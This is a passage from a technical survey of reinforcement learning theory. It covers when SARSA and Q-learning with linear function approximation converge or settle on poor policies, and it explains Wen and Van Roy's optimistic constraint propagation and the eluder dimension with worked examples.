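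Melo and colleagues extended this to ordinary SARSA, which changes its policy at every step. The corrected version of their paper states the theorem for finitely many states and a policy that gives every action at least a minimum probability. The weights then converge with probability 1 if C is below some threshold C₀. In the proof, moving the fitted values towards the current target shrinks the distance to the fixed point at a rate c, while changes in the policy can enlarge it at a rate λ proportional to C. If C is small enough, λ is below c and the distance keeps shrinking. The rate c is proportional to 1 − γ, so the proof allows less change in the policy as γ approaches 1. The threshold also depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner usually does not know.

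Zou, Xu and Liang (2019) added a convergence rate in *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*. Their version of SARSA pulls the weights back into a ball of radius R whenever they leave it. For a sufficiently smooth policy, the mean squared distance to the fixed point after T steps is of order log³T/T. Their condition on C becomes stricter as R grows.

### The price of a smooth policy

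A smooth policy cannot respond sharply to small differences in value. In the machine example, Q* is 7 for running a worn machine and 7.5 for repairing it. Suppose the owner knows these values exactly but chooses by softmax with temperature τ. The table gives the chance of a repair and the resulting value of a worn machine. The second column gives 1/(4τ), the change in the chance of a repair per unit change in the difference between the two values when the actions are nearly tied.

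| Temperature τ | Steepness at a tie | Chance of repairing | Value of a worn machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 52% | 7.04 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 62% | 7.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 7.29 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 99% | 7.50 |

Choosing by coin toss would give 7, and the best policy gives 7.5. To get most of that extra 0.5, the owner needs a steep policy, and the smaller the best action's lead, the steeper it must be, but the convergence theorems require a policy that is not steep.

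Practitioners mostly use policies that the theorems do not cover. Zhang and colleagues list experiments with ε-greedy policies at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, as well as Rummery and Niranjan's robot task, in which the temperature fell from 0.05 to 0.01. An ε-greedy policy is the limit of softmax policies with exploration as the temperature falls to zero, so no finite C applies to it.

Melo and colleagues see little hope of keeping their condition satisfied when SARSA with basis functions starts from a smooth policy and gradually makes it greedy, because the greedy policy is in general a discontinuous function of the weights. The proof also needs each action to have a minimum probability, which disappears as the policy becomes greedy. With a table of values, by contrast, SARSA does converge to the optimal policy if exploration fades at a suitable rate.

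Realizability does not resolve this conflict. If Q* is in the span, its weights are a fixed point of SARSA with a purely greedy policy, because Q* equals its own one-step update. But the theorems exclude greedy policies, and when the policy explores, SARSA estimates that policy's values instead of Q*. Suppose the owner repairs a worn machine 95 per cent of the time, as ε-greedy does with ε = 0.1. The true values of this policy are about 6.97 for running a worn machine, 7.49 for repairing it and 10 for running a sound one. Weights that match the first two values give 10.09 for the third. The basis that fits Q* exactly therefore cannot exactly fit the values of the policy SARSA follows, although the error here is small.

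### A rate for steeper policies

Zhang and colleagues give up convergence to a point to allow steeper policies. They study the same version of SARSA as Zou and colleagues, which confines the weights to a ball. For any finite C, they bound the long-run distance between the weights and the target of the current policy. If the product of C and the largest reward is also small enough, the weights approach a region around a single fixed point. The part of the error that disappears over time shrinks roughly as 1/√T. The condition on C and the largest reward no longer becomes stricter as the ball grows.

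C can therefore be large if the rewards are small, but this helps less than it seems to. If all rewards shrink by a factor of ten, the fitted values and the differences between actions shrink with them, so at an unchanged temperature the learner behaves as it would with the original rewards at ten times the temperature. In the rerun of Gordon's example, SARSA chattered at a temperature of 0.01 and stopped chattering when the rewards were ten times smaller. With rewards four times larger than the original, it chattered but did not diverge. Each of these curves comes from a single run.

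Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the region is small only compared with the ball and can be very large by other measures. They also say that their theorem concerns the size of the weights, not the performance of the policy, so half of Sutton's question remains open.

Bounded weights do not guarantee convergence in Q-learning either. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) builds on a proof that the weights stay bounded under a modified softmax policy with extra exploration. The same assumptions guarantee that the projected Bellman equation has a solution. Outside a few special settings, it was not known whether that solution is unique or whether Q-learning converges to it. The paper finds that convergence requires far more structure than these assumptions provide.

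### The theorems against the four questions

Even when convergence is certain, the limit can be worse than random choice. Young and Sutton show this with a variant of their example in which the left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1. Going left still earns a total of 0, going right still earns 2, and the same pairs of states share weights.

Let L be the weight for the value of going left and R the weight for the value of going right. The two states that share R both have a reward of −1. The one on the right leads to a state with value L, and the one on the left ends the episode. If the learner goes right with probability ρ, SARSA's target satisfies R = −1 + ρL, so L − R = 1 + (1 − ρ)L. Since L is never negative in this example, L exceeds R by at least 1 under every policy.

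At a high enough temperature, a softmax policy changes slowly enough for SARSA to converge here. But the policy it converges to always goes right less than half the time, so it earns less than 1, the average reward from choosing by coin toss. Lowering the temperature makes this policy worse. In Young and Sutton's experiments, Q-learning and two actor-critic methods, which learn a separate policy alongside the values, all consistently converged to the inferior path. A policy-gradient method that estimates the slope of the expected reward directly, without a fitted value function, avoids this problem because the best policy it can represent is always a fixed point.

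The table compares the results on three questions from the opening section: whether the weights settle, whether the decisions are good, and how much data the method needs.

| Result | Weights | Decisions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | Reach a bounded region | No guarantee | No rate |
| Perkins and Precup | Converge if the policy is smooth enough | No guarantee | No rate, and each policy needs a full evaluation |
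| Melo and colleagues | Converge if the policy is smooth enough | No guarantee | No rate |
| Zou and colleagues | Converge if the policy is smooth enough | No guarantee | Squared error of order log³T/T |
| Zhang and colleagues | Approach a region if C times the largest reward is small | No guarantee | Roughly 1/√T, down to the region |
| Bertsekas | May keep oscillating | Bounded loss if every evaluation is accurate | No rate |

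The fourth question, computing time, is not a separate obstacle for SARSA. Each update takes a number of operations proportional to d, plus the work of comparing the actions, so the total time depends mainly on the number of steps.

The log³T/T rate does not guarantee that SARSA needs only polynomially many samples, because the bound of Zou and colleagues also contains a factor of 1/w², where w measures how strongly the data correct an error in the weights. If some weight matters only in a state that the policy almost never reaches, w is tiny. In a chain like Wen and Van Roy's, where ε-greedy exploration takes exponentially many episodes to reach the only reward, w can be exponentially small in the length of the chain. The bound can then require exponentially many steps.

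## Stable convergence to a wrong policy with Q* in the span

Including Q* in the basis does not guarantee that Q-learning finds a good policy. In two small problems, one of the two basis functions is Q* itself, yet Q-learning can still settle on a policy far worse than the best one. The SARSA examples that oscillate or settle badly do not show this, because no choice of weights in them reproduces Q*.

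### How a policy confirms itself

Bertsekas's division of the weights into regions, one for each greedy policy, applies to Q-learning too. With two actions in each of two states, there are at most four regions. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change how the actions rank, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin.

Inside a region, Q-learning's average update has the same form as SARSA's, α(b − Aθ), and moves θ towards the policy's target if A is positive definite. If that target lies in the policy's region, fitting the data that the policy produces makes the same policy greedy again.

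When Q* is in the span, the optimal policy is always a fixed point of learning. Q* equals its own one-step update, so the average update at the weights that represent Q* is zero whatever the data.

A suboptimal policy π can also be greedy with respect to the values fitted to it, but only if its true action values Q^π lie outside the span. If Q^π were in the span, the fit would recover it exactly, so π would be greedy with respect to Q^π. Q^π would then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, and π would be optimal. Having Q* in the span does not guarantee that Q^π is in it too, so it does not rule out such suboptimal policies.

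### One starting point, three outcomes

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) gives a problem with two states, two actions (called A and B here), and a discount factor of 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that state 1 comes next | First basis function (Q*) | Second basis function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.031 | 0.380 | 1.919 | 0.112 |
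| 1 | B | 0.785 | 0.124 | 2.581 | −0.659 |
| 2 | A | −0.282 | 0.786 | 1.912 | 1.679 |
| 2 | B | −0.418 | 0.426 | 1.560 | −0.168 |

The weights 1 and 0 give Q* exactly, and the optimal policy takes B in state 1 and A in state 2.

Gopalan and Thoppe ran a linear version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning that learns from a store of recent transitions and computes its labels with an older copy of the weights. They set ε to 0.05 and started three runs from the same weights, whose greedy policy was already optimal. One run reached the weights for Q*, another settled on a suboptimal policy, and the third ended up switching between two suboptimal policies.

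The targets of the four policies explain all three outcomes. The next table lists these targets for Q-learning on data that match the long-run frequencies of the current ε-greedy policy, and the value of each greedy policy from either state.

| Action in state 1, action in state 2 | Target weights | Greedy policy at the target | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A (optimal) | (1, 0) | B, A | 2.58 | 1.91 |
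| B, B | (0.23, −0.59) | B, B | 0.39 | −0.55 |
| A, A | (−0.61, −0.14) | A, B | −1.34 | −1.52 |
| A, B | (−1.18, 0.69) | A, A | −2.38 | −2.76 |

Learning stays at the policy of always taking B because it tries A in state 2 only once in 40 visits. Taking A there once and B ever after is worth −0.11, compared with −0.55 for always taking B. But the fitted values at this policy's target are −0.56 for A and 0.46 for B. The two weights fit the frequent actions more closely than the rare one, and the resulting error ranks B above A in state 2.

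Neither of the other two policies is greedy at its own target, because each one's target lies in the other's region. A learner that always takes A moves towards weights that make B greedy in state 2. Once it switches to B there, it moves back towards weights that make A greedy.

### The sliding limit

The usual analysis of such updates replaces the small random steps with a differential equation for their average direction. This fails when the direction jumps at a boundary. Suppose a single weight moves down at speed 1 when it is positive and up at speed 1 otherwise. With shrinking steps it converges to zero, but the differential equation has no solution that stays at zero, because its direction there is +1.

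A differential inclusion allows a set of directions at each point instead of a single one. Inside a region, Gopalan and Thoppe allow only the average update for that region's policy. On a boundary, they allow every weighted average of the updates on the two sides. In the example with one weight, the allowed directions at zero run from −1 to +1, which includes 0, so the weight can stay at zero.

Under their theorem, the weights stay bounded with probability 1 and converge to a closed, connected set in which a solution of the inclusion can remain forever. Any two points in the set can be connected by following solutions for long stretches, with arbitrarily small jumps between stretches. The theorem assumes linearly independent basis functions, the usual step sizes, a unique long-run distribution for every ε-greedy policy, and a positive definite A in every region. SARSA always meets the last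 condition, while Q-learning meets it in this problem but may not in others. If the condition fails, the weights still converge to such a set in runs where they stay bounded.

In the problem above, the theorem leaves four possible limit points. Two are the targets of the self-confirming policies. The third is an unstable balance point on a boundary, and random variation eventually moves the weights away from it. The fourth lies on the boundary between the regions of the two remaining policies, (A, A) and (A, B). The average updates on the two sides of this boundary point in opposite directions, and the weights slide along it until the updates cancel. Based on the published numbers, this happens at about (−1.07, 0.20), with a mix of 11 per cent of the update for (A, A) and 89 per cent of the update for (A, B). The weights therefore settle, but the policy keeps alternating between the two worst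 policies in the table and is the worse one most of the time.

Gopalan and Thoppe do not formally prove that their list of limits is complete. Their theorem covers a cleaner algorithm than the DQN they ran, one that draws each state afresh from the current policy's long-run distribution. Their simulations of this algorithm show the same kinds of behaviour. They conjecture that the weights in Gordon's chattering example also settle if the step sizes shrink, at a point that varies from run to run.

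The discontinuity does no harm when a table stores every value separately. The boundaries between greedy policies remain, but the average update on either side reduces the largest error relative to Q*. Gopalan and Thoppe use this to prove that Q-learning with a table converges to Q*. When values share weights, the updates on the two sides of a boundary need not reduce the same measure of error.

### Reliable convergence to the worst policy

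Runs on the first problem end differently, so a practitioner might notice that something is wrong. Gopalan and Thoppe also describe a problem in which every run of Q-learning converges to the same weights, and the greedy policy for those weights is the worst of the four deterministic policies. This problem also has two states and two actions, with a discount factor of 0.75 and ε = 0.1.

In this problem, however, Q* is not in the span. Its four values are about −0.34 and −1.54 in the first state, and 0.72 and 0.61 in the second. Weights of about −0.53 and 0.19 match the value of the best action in each state, but they give −0.004 where Q* is −1.54. The basis can still express the optimal policy. For example, the weights −0.1 and −1 rank the actions correctly in both states, although they give the wrong values.

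The worst policy's target, about (−2.05, −2.75), lies in that policy's own region, and trajectories from the other three regions eventually enter that region. The policy's values from the two states are −4.36 and −1.86, compared with −0.34 and 0.72 for the best policy. The example shows stable convergence to a very bad policy, but it does not show failure under realizability.

### A second cost function in the basis

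In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Prashant Mehta and Sean Meyn construct an example in which Q-learning converges to a wrong limit. They minimise costs, so the greedy action is the one with the lowest fitted value. The first basis function is Q* for the true cost. The second, Q′, is the optimal action-value function for the same transitions with a different cost. The discount factor is 0.75.

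| State | Action | True cost | Second cost | Chance that state 0 comes next | Q* | Q′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.3346 | 3.3346 | 0.2164 | 4.9351 | 6.5603 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.0275 | 4.4942 | 0.6077 | 2.9238 | 8.5661 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3374 | 0.8280 | 0.8437 | 4.4121 | 5.4102 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2424 | 0.2424 | 0.3130 | 1.9160 | 3.6770 |

The paper prints 3.5603 as the first entry of Q′, but that number does not satisfy the Bellman equation. Under the second cost, the best policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. Its values v₀ and v₁ therefore satisfy

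v₀ = 3.3346 + 0.75 (0.2164 v₀ + 0.7836 v₁)

v₁ = 0.2424 + 0.75 (0.3130 v₀ + 0.6870 v₁).

The solution is v₀ = 6.5603 and v₁ = 3.6770. The other three printed entries of Q′ agree with these values, so 3.5603 is evidently a misprint.

The optimal policy for the true cost takes action 1 in both states. At the weights (1, 0), the fitted function is Q*, so the greedy policy is optimal. At the weights (0, 1), the fitted function is Q′. The greedy policy then correctly takes action 1 in state 1, but it takes action 0 in state 0 because Q′ is lower for action 0 (6.56) than for action 1 (8.57).

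The two costs are equal only for the two state-action pairs that this second policy uses. Without exploration, the learner observes a cost of 3.3346 in state 0 and 0.2424 in state 1, as Q′ predicts. The average update is therefore zero, so (0, 1) solves the projected Bellman equation, as does (1, 0).

The fitted values for these two pairs are even correct. Following the second policy really does cost 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1, while the optimal policy costs 2.92 and 1.92. The error that matters is in the action not taken. Taking action 1 once in state 0 and then returning to the second policy would cost

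1.0275 + 0.75 (0.6077 × 6.5603 + 0.3923 × 3.6770) = 5.10.

This is less than 6.56, so a learner with the correct figure would switch to action 1. The fitted value of 8.57 makes action 1 look worse.

### A little exploration is not enough

Mehta and Meyn train with what they call a tamed Gibbs policy. The learner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise chooses by softmax at temperature √(1 + ‖θ‖²)/κ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. A larger κ makes the policy greedier. They use κ = 20 and ε = 0.001. Near (0, 1), the softmax almost never picks the other action, so the learner tries it about once in 2,000 visits.

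On those rare visits, the observed cost is 3.47 below the second cost in state 0 and 1.51 above it in state 1. These errors are large but have almost no weight in the average, so the wrong solution moves only from (0, 1) to (0.0076, 0.9942), and its greedy policy stays the same.

Mehta and Meyn also prove that both solutions are stable. The greedy policy does not change near either solution, so without exploration, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's 1997 analysis applies, and the average update moves the weights towards the solution. A sufficiently small change to the training policy preserves this property, so both solutions remain stable when ε is small and κ is large. The argument also extends to ε-greedy policies.

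Directly minimising the squared Bellman error, as Baird's residual algorithms do, does not remove the problem. Under the second policy without exploration, that error is zero at (0, 1) because the learner never visits the pairs where it would be nonzero. With the small amount of exploration above, Mehta and Meyn find exactly two local minima.

To see how often Q-learning reaches each solution, they ran it 500 times from the weights (0.5, 0.6), for 5,000 steps each. The greedy action in state 0 depends almost exactly on which weight is larger, so this start is just inside the wrong policy's region. They chose it to divide the runs roughly equally between the two solutions, so the split does not estimate how often Q-learning fails from a typical start. The runs do show that random variation alone can determine whether Q-learning reaches a policy that costs 2.92 from state 0 or one that costs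 6.56.

They suggest running the algorithm many times, estimating the cost of each resulting policy by simulation, and keeping the best. If half the runs succeed, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about one in a thousand. But no theorem gives a lower bound on the share of successful runs in general, and comparing the policies requires more data.

### Bounded weights with several solutions

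The tamed Gibbs policy keeps the weights bounded. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) credits Meyn (2024) with the proof, which does not require Q* to be in the span or the training policy to be close to optimal.

The reason is again the match between the policy and its data. When the weights are very large, the rewards hardly matter. The average change in the squared length of the weights is then roughly proportional to

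−E[Q̂²] + γ E[Q̂ Q̂′],

where Q̂ is the fitted value of the current state and action, Q̂′ is the fitted value of the greedy action in the next state, and E denotes a long-run average. If the learner acts greedily, Q̂ and Q̂′ have the same long-run distribution, so the average of their product cannot exceed E[Q̂²]. The sum is then at most −(1 − γ)E[Q̂²], and the weights shrink. Random actions break the match, so ε must be small, but it must also be positive so that the data constrain every weight. *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) gives the corresponding inequality when ε is below a threshold and κ is large enough. The temperature rises with the length of the weights so that the policy does not become ever steeper as they grow.

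Liu and colleagues add a rate for the unmodified algorithm, which uses neither a store of old transitions nor a separate copy of the weights. With step sizes proportional to 1/t, the effect of the starting weights on the weights' mean squared length shrinks as a power of t, but a constant remains however long the learner runs. They also prove that tabular Q-learning converges to Q* itself under a softmax policy with added exploration.

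The remaining constant matters because a bound on the length of the weight vector does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. In Mehta and Meyn's example, (1, 0) and (0.0076, 0.9942) both have a length of about 1. Under the same assumptions, they prove convergence only for a single weight. The weight then converges to one of finitely many solutions, and which one can differ from run to run. With two weights, their theory does not rule out that the weights end up cycling forever.

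### Training on random actions

If the learner fails because it rarely tries other actions, it could choose every action at random during training and use the greedy policy only afterwards. This works in Mehta and Meyn's example. At (0, 1), the learner regularly sees the costs that contradict Q′, and its weights move away from those for Q′. Q* becomes the only solution, and the average updates lead to it from any starting weights. As ε rises from 0.001 to 1, the wrong solution moves continuously to the weights for Q*.

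The same paper gives a problem with a single weight in which random training causes instability. The state is a real number x, which moves to 0.5x plus noise whichever action the learner takes. The discount factor is 0.9. With σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), the basis function is 1 + σ(−1 − x) for action 0 and σ(x) for action 1, so it is always above 1 for action 0 and below 1 for action 1.

If the weight is negative, action 0 has the lower fitted cost in every state, so every label uses the larger basis function, while half of the randomly chosen actions have the smaller one. As in the two-state example, where the labels also always used the larger basis function, a sufficiently negative weight grows more negative with each average update. The cost is x² for action 0 and x² + w for action 1, for a constant w. When w is 10, the projected Bellman equation has two solutions, and a weight that starts below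 the lower one diverges. When w is −10, the equation has no solution, and the weight diverges from every starting value.

Training with the tamed Gibbs policy restores stability, because a learner with a negative weight then takes action 0 nearly all the time and the data match the labels. The example shows that random training is not a safe general replacement for a policy that follows the fitted values. It does not show that random training fails when Q* is in the span, because Q* is outside the span here, where the costs grow with x² while the basis functions stay between 0 and 2.

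Further conditions can make a fixed training policy safe. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, assume that, whichever policy is greedy, each diagonal entry of the matrix governing the average update is negative and larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined. Lee and Lim, in their 2026 work on switching systems, consider the matrices that different greedy policies apply to the error. If products of these matrices shrink exponentially, whatever the order of the policies, the average updates converge. Either condition gives the projected Bellman equation a unique solution, which must be Q* if Q* is in the span. But neither condition follows from realizability, because both also depend on the transitions, the basis and the training data.

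Without realizability, convergence guarantees much less. Lim and Lee point out that even a unique limit need not give the optimal policy. They also construct a case with two solutions, in which Q-learning converges to the worse one if it starts near it. Q* is outside the span in this case, since neither solution satisfies the Bellman equation.

More exploration can also create a solution that has the right policy but that Q-learning cannot reach. Lim and Lee's example has one state, two actions with basis function values of 0.5 and 1, and a discount factor of 0.99. Both rewards are negative. Suppose the second action has the higher reward. If the learner takes the non-greedy action less than about 4 per cent of the time, the only solution has a negative weight, which makes the first action greedy. Above that level, a second solution appears with a positive weight, which makes the second action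 greedy. The average updates move the weight away from this second solution, while the solution with the wrong policy remains stable.

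## Optimistic constraint propagation in deterministic systems

In the examples so far, the learner observes the relevant rewards but computes bad weights from them. A learner can also fail because it never reaches the reward, and a correct basis does not prevent that either. Wen and Van Roy designed optimistic constraint propagation (OCP) to address both problems. With a linear basis, its guarantee requires only that Q* is in the span, but it applies only to deterministic systems, where each action in a given state has one possible reward and next state.

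### A reward that random exploration almost never finds

Wen and Van Roy describe a chain of N states, numbered 0 to N − 1. Every episode starts in state 0 and lasts N steps. One action moves the learner one state to the right. The other moves it one state to the left, or leaves it in place if it is in state 0. The learner cannot leave the last state, and each step taken from there gives a reward of 1. All other steps give 0. Reaching the last state takes at least N − 1 steps, so the learner's total reward is 1 if it moves right on each of the first N − 1 steps and 0 otherwise.

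Suppose all fitted values start at zero and the learner breaks ties at random. Until its first success it receives only zero rewards, so the values stay tied and it chooses both actions with equal probability, under either ε-greedy or softmax exploration. An episode succeeds with probability 1/2^(N−1), so the first success takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average. For N = 50 states, that is 5.6 × 10¹⁴ episodes, or about 18 years at a million episodes a second.

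The wait is just as long if the only basis function is Q* itself. Among the choices that can come up in an episode, Q* is 1 if every move so far, including the one being considered, is to the right, and 0 otherwise, except that both actions are worth 1 in the last state. A weight of 1 reproduces Q*, and any positive weight makes the greedy policy optimal. But if the weight starts at zero, every fitted value and every label is zero, so the weight does not change until the first success, which takes 2^(N−1) episodes on average. That success makes the weight positive, and the greedy policy is optimal from then on.

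The result depends on the starting values. In *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), a neural network with ε-greedy exploration solved a chain in which the same action was correct everywhere. The paper attributes this to the network's tendency to predict one action in all states, so its main experiments randomise which action is correct at each step. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) proves a lower bound for ε-greedy exploration on a similar problem, where one wrong action moves the learner to a bad chain for the rest of the episode. The proof must specify the fitted values of untried actions because ε-greedy's behaviour depends on them.

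### Optimism, and how fitting can destroy it

When the learner stores its values in a table, high starting values remove the exponential wait. Suppose every entry starts at 1, the highest total reward possible in an episode. Actions that don't lead to reward lose value as the learner tries them, while untried actions stay at 1, so the learner tries those next. According to Wen and Van Roy, the total loss on the chain then grows at most linearly with the number of states.

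When values share weights, an observation about one action also changes the estimates for others. If we add a constant basis function to the chain, so that the fitted value is θ₁Q* + θ₂, and start with θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 1, then every fitted value starts at 1. The learner is therefore optimistic at the start, and Q* is in the span of the basis functions.

Since all the values are tied, the learner moves at random and almost certainly goes left at some point. At every step but the last, the label equals the fitted value, so Q-learning changes nothing. At the last step the reward is 0 but the fitted value is 1, so the update lowers θ₂. It does not change θ₁, because Q* is 0 there. Lowering θ₂ lowers the estimate for every action. The estimate for the first move to the right falls below its true value of 1, though the learner has no evidence against it. The values remain tied, so the learner keeps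 moving at random while θ₂ falls towards 0, and the average wait is again 2^(N−1) episodes.

The failed episode showed that θ₂ should be 0 but provided no information about θ₁. A method that stores a single weight vector must still give θ₁ a value, and here that value stayed at 0.

### The algorithm step by step

OCP stores a set of candidate functions instead of a single estimate. With linear basis functions, the set initially contains every weighted sum of them. *Efficient Exploration and Value Function Generalization in Deterministic Systems*, the conference version of Wen and Van Roy's work, lists the steps of an episode, paraphrased below.

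1. For each action in the current state, find the highest value that any candidate gives it. Take the action for which this value is largest.
2. Observe the reward r and the next state x′. Each candidate Q now implies a label for the action just taken, which is r plus the highest value of Q at x′. Let U be the largest of these labels and L the smallest. At the last step there is no next state, so U and L both equal r.
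3. Record the constraint that the value of the action just taken lies between L and U.
4. When the episode ends, remove every candidate that violates a recorded constraint.

For a step t before the last, the two bounds are

U = r + sup max Q_{t+1}(x′,a) and L = r + inf max Q_{t+1}(x′,a),

where the maximum is over actions a, and the supremum and infimum are over the candidates at the start of the episode. The bounds at one step therefore use what earlier episodes established about the next step. Information enters with the last reward of an episode and moves backward through the steps as episodes accumulate.

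When Q* is in the span, the constraints never conflict, because Q* satisfies all of them. Otherwise they can conflict, so OCP processes them in order of increasing upper bound, taking the more recent first when bounds are equal. It skips any constraint that would leave no candidates.

When a table stores each value separately, OCP is the same as Q-learning with a step size of 1 and infinite starting values, but the two methods differ when values share weights. As long as Q* is in the span of the basis functions, OCP's candidate set can only shrink, so there are no weights that could diverge or chatter.

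### OCP on the chain

In this example, the chain has Q* as its only basis function and one weight θ for all steps. In state 0, moving right has the value θ, which has no upper limit over the candidates, and moving left has the value 0 for every θ, so OCP moves right. The same is true in each later state, so OCP reaches the reward in its first episode. The last step then gives the constraint θ = 1.

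With the constant function added, neither action's value has an upper limit at the start, so OCP may move left. The last reward of that episode is 0, which fixes θ₂ at 0 and leaves θ₁ free. In the next episode, moving left has value 0 and moving right still has no upper limit, so OCP moves right all the way. It fails once, whereas Q-learning with the same basis functions failed 2^(N−1) times on average.

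Wen and Van Roy also allow separate weights for each step of the episode, since optimal values usually depend on how much time is left. Suppose each step has its own θ₁ and θ₂, and OCP always breaks ties by moving left. The first episode determines θ₂ only for the last step. The second also determines it for the next-to-last step, because the value after that step is now known. Learning continues to move backward one step per episode. On a chain of 50 states, OCP fails for 50 episodes before it has determined that moving left at the start is worth 0, and it succeeds in the 51st.

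OCP also handles an episodic version of the two-state example, in which all rewards are zero and fitted value iteration diverged. The last step of the first episode gives the constraint θ = 0 or 2θ = 0, and either one sets the weight to zero.

### The eluder dimension

The number of episodes that OCP needs depends on how many values it must observe before the rest follow. Russo and Van Roy, in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduced a measure of this and explained it with a politician who wants to hide a position from reporters but can't tell them anything that follows from earlier statements. The measure is how many statements the politician can make before the position is clear.

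For OCP, an input is a combination of state, action and step. An input depends on a set of other inputs if any two functions in the class that agree on the whole set also agree on that input. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no input depends on the ones before it.

In the machine example with two weights, the values of running and repairing a worn machine determine the value of a sound one, so the eluder dimension is 2. For weighted sums of basis functions in general, the eluder dimension equals the ordinary dimension of the span, which is at most d if all steps share one weight vector and at most dH if each step has its own. For a table with separate entries for each step, it is the number of states times the number of actions times H.

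A finite class of M functions has eluder dimension at most M − 1. If we group the functions that agree on every input so far, we start with one group, and each independent input splits at least one group. There can never be more than M groups, so at most M − 1 inputs can be independent.

Russo and Van Roy use a class that reaches this limit to show how the eluder dimension differs from the measures of ordinary statistics. Exactly one of n actions has a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. Predicting the reward of a random action is easy, since always guessing 0 is wrong only once in n times, but finding the rewarded action is hard because each failed attempt rules out only that action. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how much data is needed for prediction, is 1 here, while the eluder dimension as defined above is n − 1.

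The measure also assumes the least helpful order of inputs. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, give the example of functions on the numbers 1 to n that are 0 below some cutoff and 1 from the cutoff on. Binary search finds the cutoff with about log₂ n observations. But someone who asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps getting 0, can never predict the next value, so the eluder dimension is n. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes the sequence as chosen by an "eluder" who wants to keep the learner uninformed for as long as possible. A bound based on this measure can therefore be pessimistic for a learner whose choices are more informative.

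A class of functions with few weights can still have a large eluder dimension if the functions are not linear in those weights. Li and colleagues show that the dimension can be exponential in the number of weights when each function is a weighted sum with negative values replaced by zero. Such a function can be zero outside a small region, so observing a zero rules out few functions, as with the n actions above. If a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid is applied to the weighted sum instead, the dimension is still at most dH, because the sum can be computed from the exact output.

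That argument needs exact values. Noisy data require a version of the measure that ignores differences below a tolerance ε. For this version, *Eluder dimension* (2026) proves an exponential lower bound for a class of losses built from sigmoid-like curves, if the weights can be large. For linear functions with bounded weights, the dimension grows only as d log(1/ε).

### At most one failure for each independent value

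Wen and Van Roy's main theorem is that if Q* is in the class, the number of episodes in which OCP earns less than the optimum is at most the eluder dimension of the class. With a linear basis, the eluder dimension is d for a shared weight vector and dH for separate weights at each step, regardless of the number of states. The theorem puts no limit on when these episodes occur. If an unfamiliar starting state first comes up in the millionth episode, OCP can still earn less than the optimum in that episode.

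The proof first shows that OCP never removes Q*. Suppose Q* is still a candidate at the start of an episode. After an action with reward r that leads to x′, the Bellman equation gives the action's true value as r plus the highest value of Q* at x′. This is the label that Q* implies, and because Q* is a candidate, it lies between the smallest label L and the largest label U. Q* therefore satisfies the new constraint and remains a candidate after the episode.

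Next, we keep a list, initially empty, of inputs whose values OCP has settled, meaning that all remaining candidates agree on them. Q* is one of these candidates, so the agreed values are those of Q*. If a new input depends on the inputs in the list, its value is settled too.

Suppose OCP takes an action b whose value is settled in this sense. For any other action a in the same state,

Q*(b) = highest candidate value of b ≥ highest candidate value of a ≥ Q*(a).

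The equality holds because all candidates agree on b. The first inequality holds because OCP chose b, and the second because Q* is a candidate. So b is optimal. If every input in an episode depends on the list, every action OCP takes is optimal and the episode has the maximum return.

Otherwise, consider the last step of the episode at which the input does not depend on the list. If it is the final step of the episode, U and L both equal the reward, so the constraint fixes the value exactly. If it comes earlier, the action that OCP takes at the next step is settled and optimal, and its value is V*(x′). No candidate gives any action at x′ more than this, because OCP chose the action with the largest candidate value. Every candidate gives the chosen action exactly this much. The highest value at x′ is therefore V*(x′) for every candidate, and

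U = L = r + V*(x′).

The constraint is now an equation that fixes the value of an independent input, and the list grows by one. Each episode therefore either is optimal or adds an independent input to the list. By definition, the list cannot be longer than the eluder dimension, which proves the theorem.

Optimism matters in the inequality between b and a. If an action that looks best has a settled value, it must be optimal. Otherwise it may be a mistake, but OCP then gains information it could not have deduced.

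### Where the proof needs a deterministic system

The proof that the constraints never exclude Q* relies on the action always producing the same reward r and next state x′, so that r + V*(x′) is the action's true value. If the outcome is random, r + V*(x′) is a sample that equals the true value only on average, and a constraint based on one sample can exclude Q*.

Suppose the owner of the worn machine already knows that the next morning's value is 10 for a sound machine and 7.5 for a worn one. U and L both equal 0.8 × 10 = 8 after a successful repair and 0.8 × 7.5 = 6 after a failed one. The true value of a repair is 7.5, so the constraint from either outcome excludes Q*. Once both outcomes have happened, the constraints conflict and OCP keeps the one with the lower upper bound, which is 6. Running the worn machine is worth 7, so the owner would stop repairing it after a single failure.

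The step that turns a constraint into an equation has the same requirement. Noisy rewards would also invalidate this step, because the last reward of an episode would no longer equal the value of the last action. The theorem's count also depends on the reward each episode actually earned. In a random system, even an optimal policy sometimes earns less by chance, so the count would have to use the policy's expected reward instead.

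Wen and Van Roy's theorem allows any sequence of starting states, including a random one, and the learner does not need to know the sequence, although Ke and colleagues list deterministic initial states as a requirement of this result.

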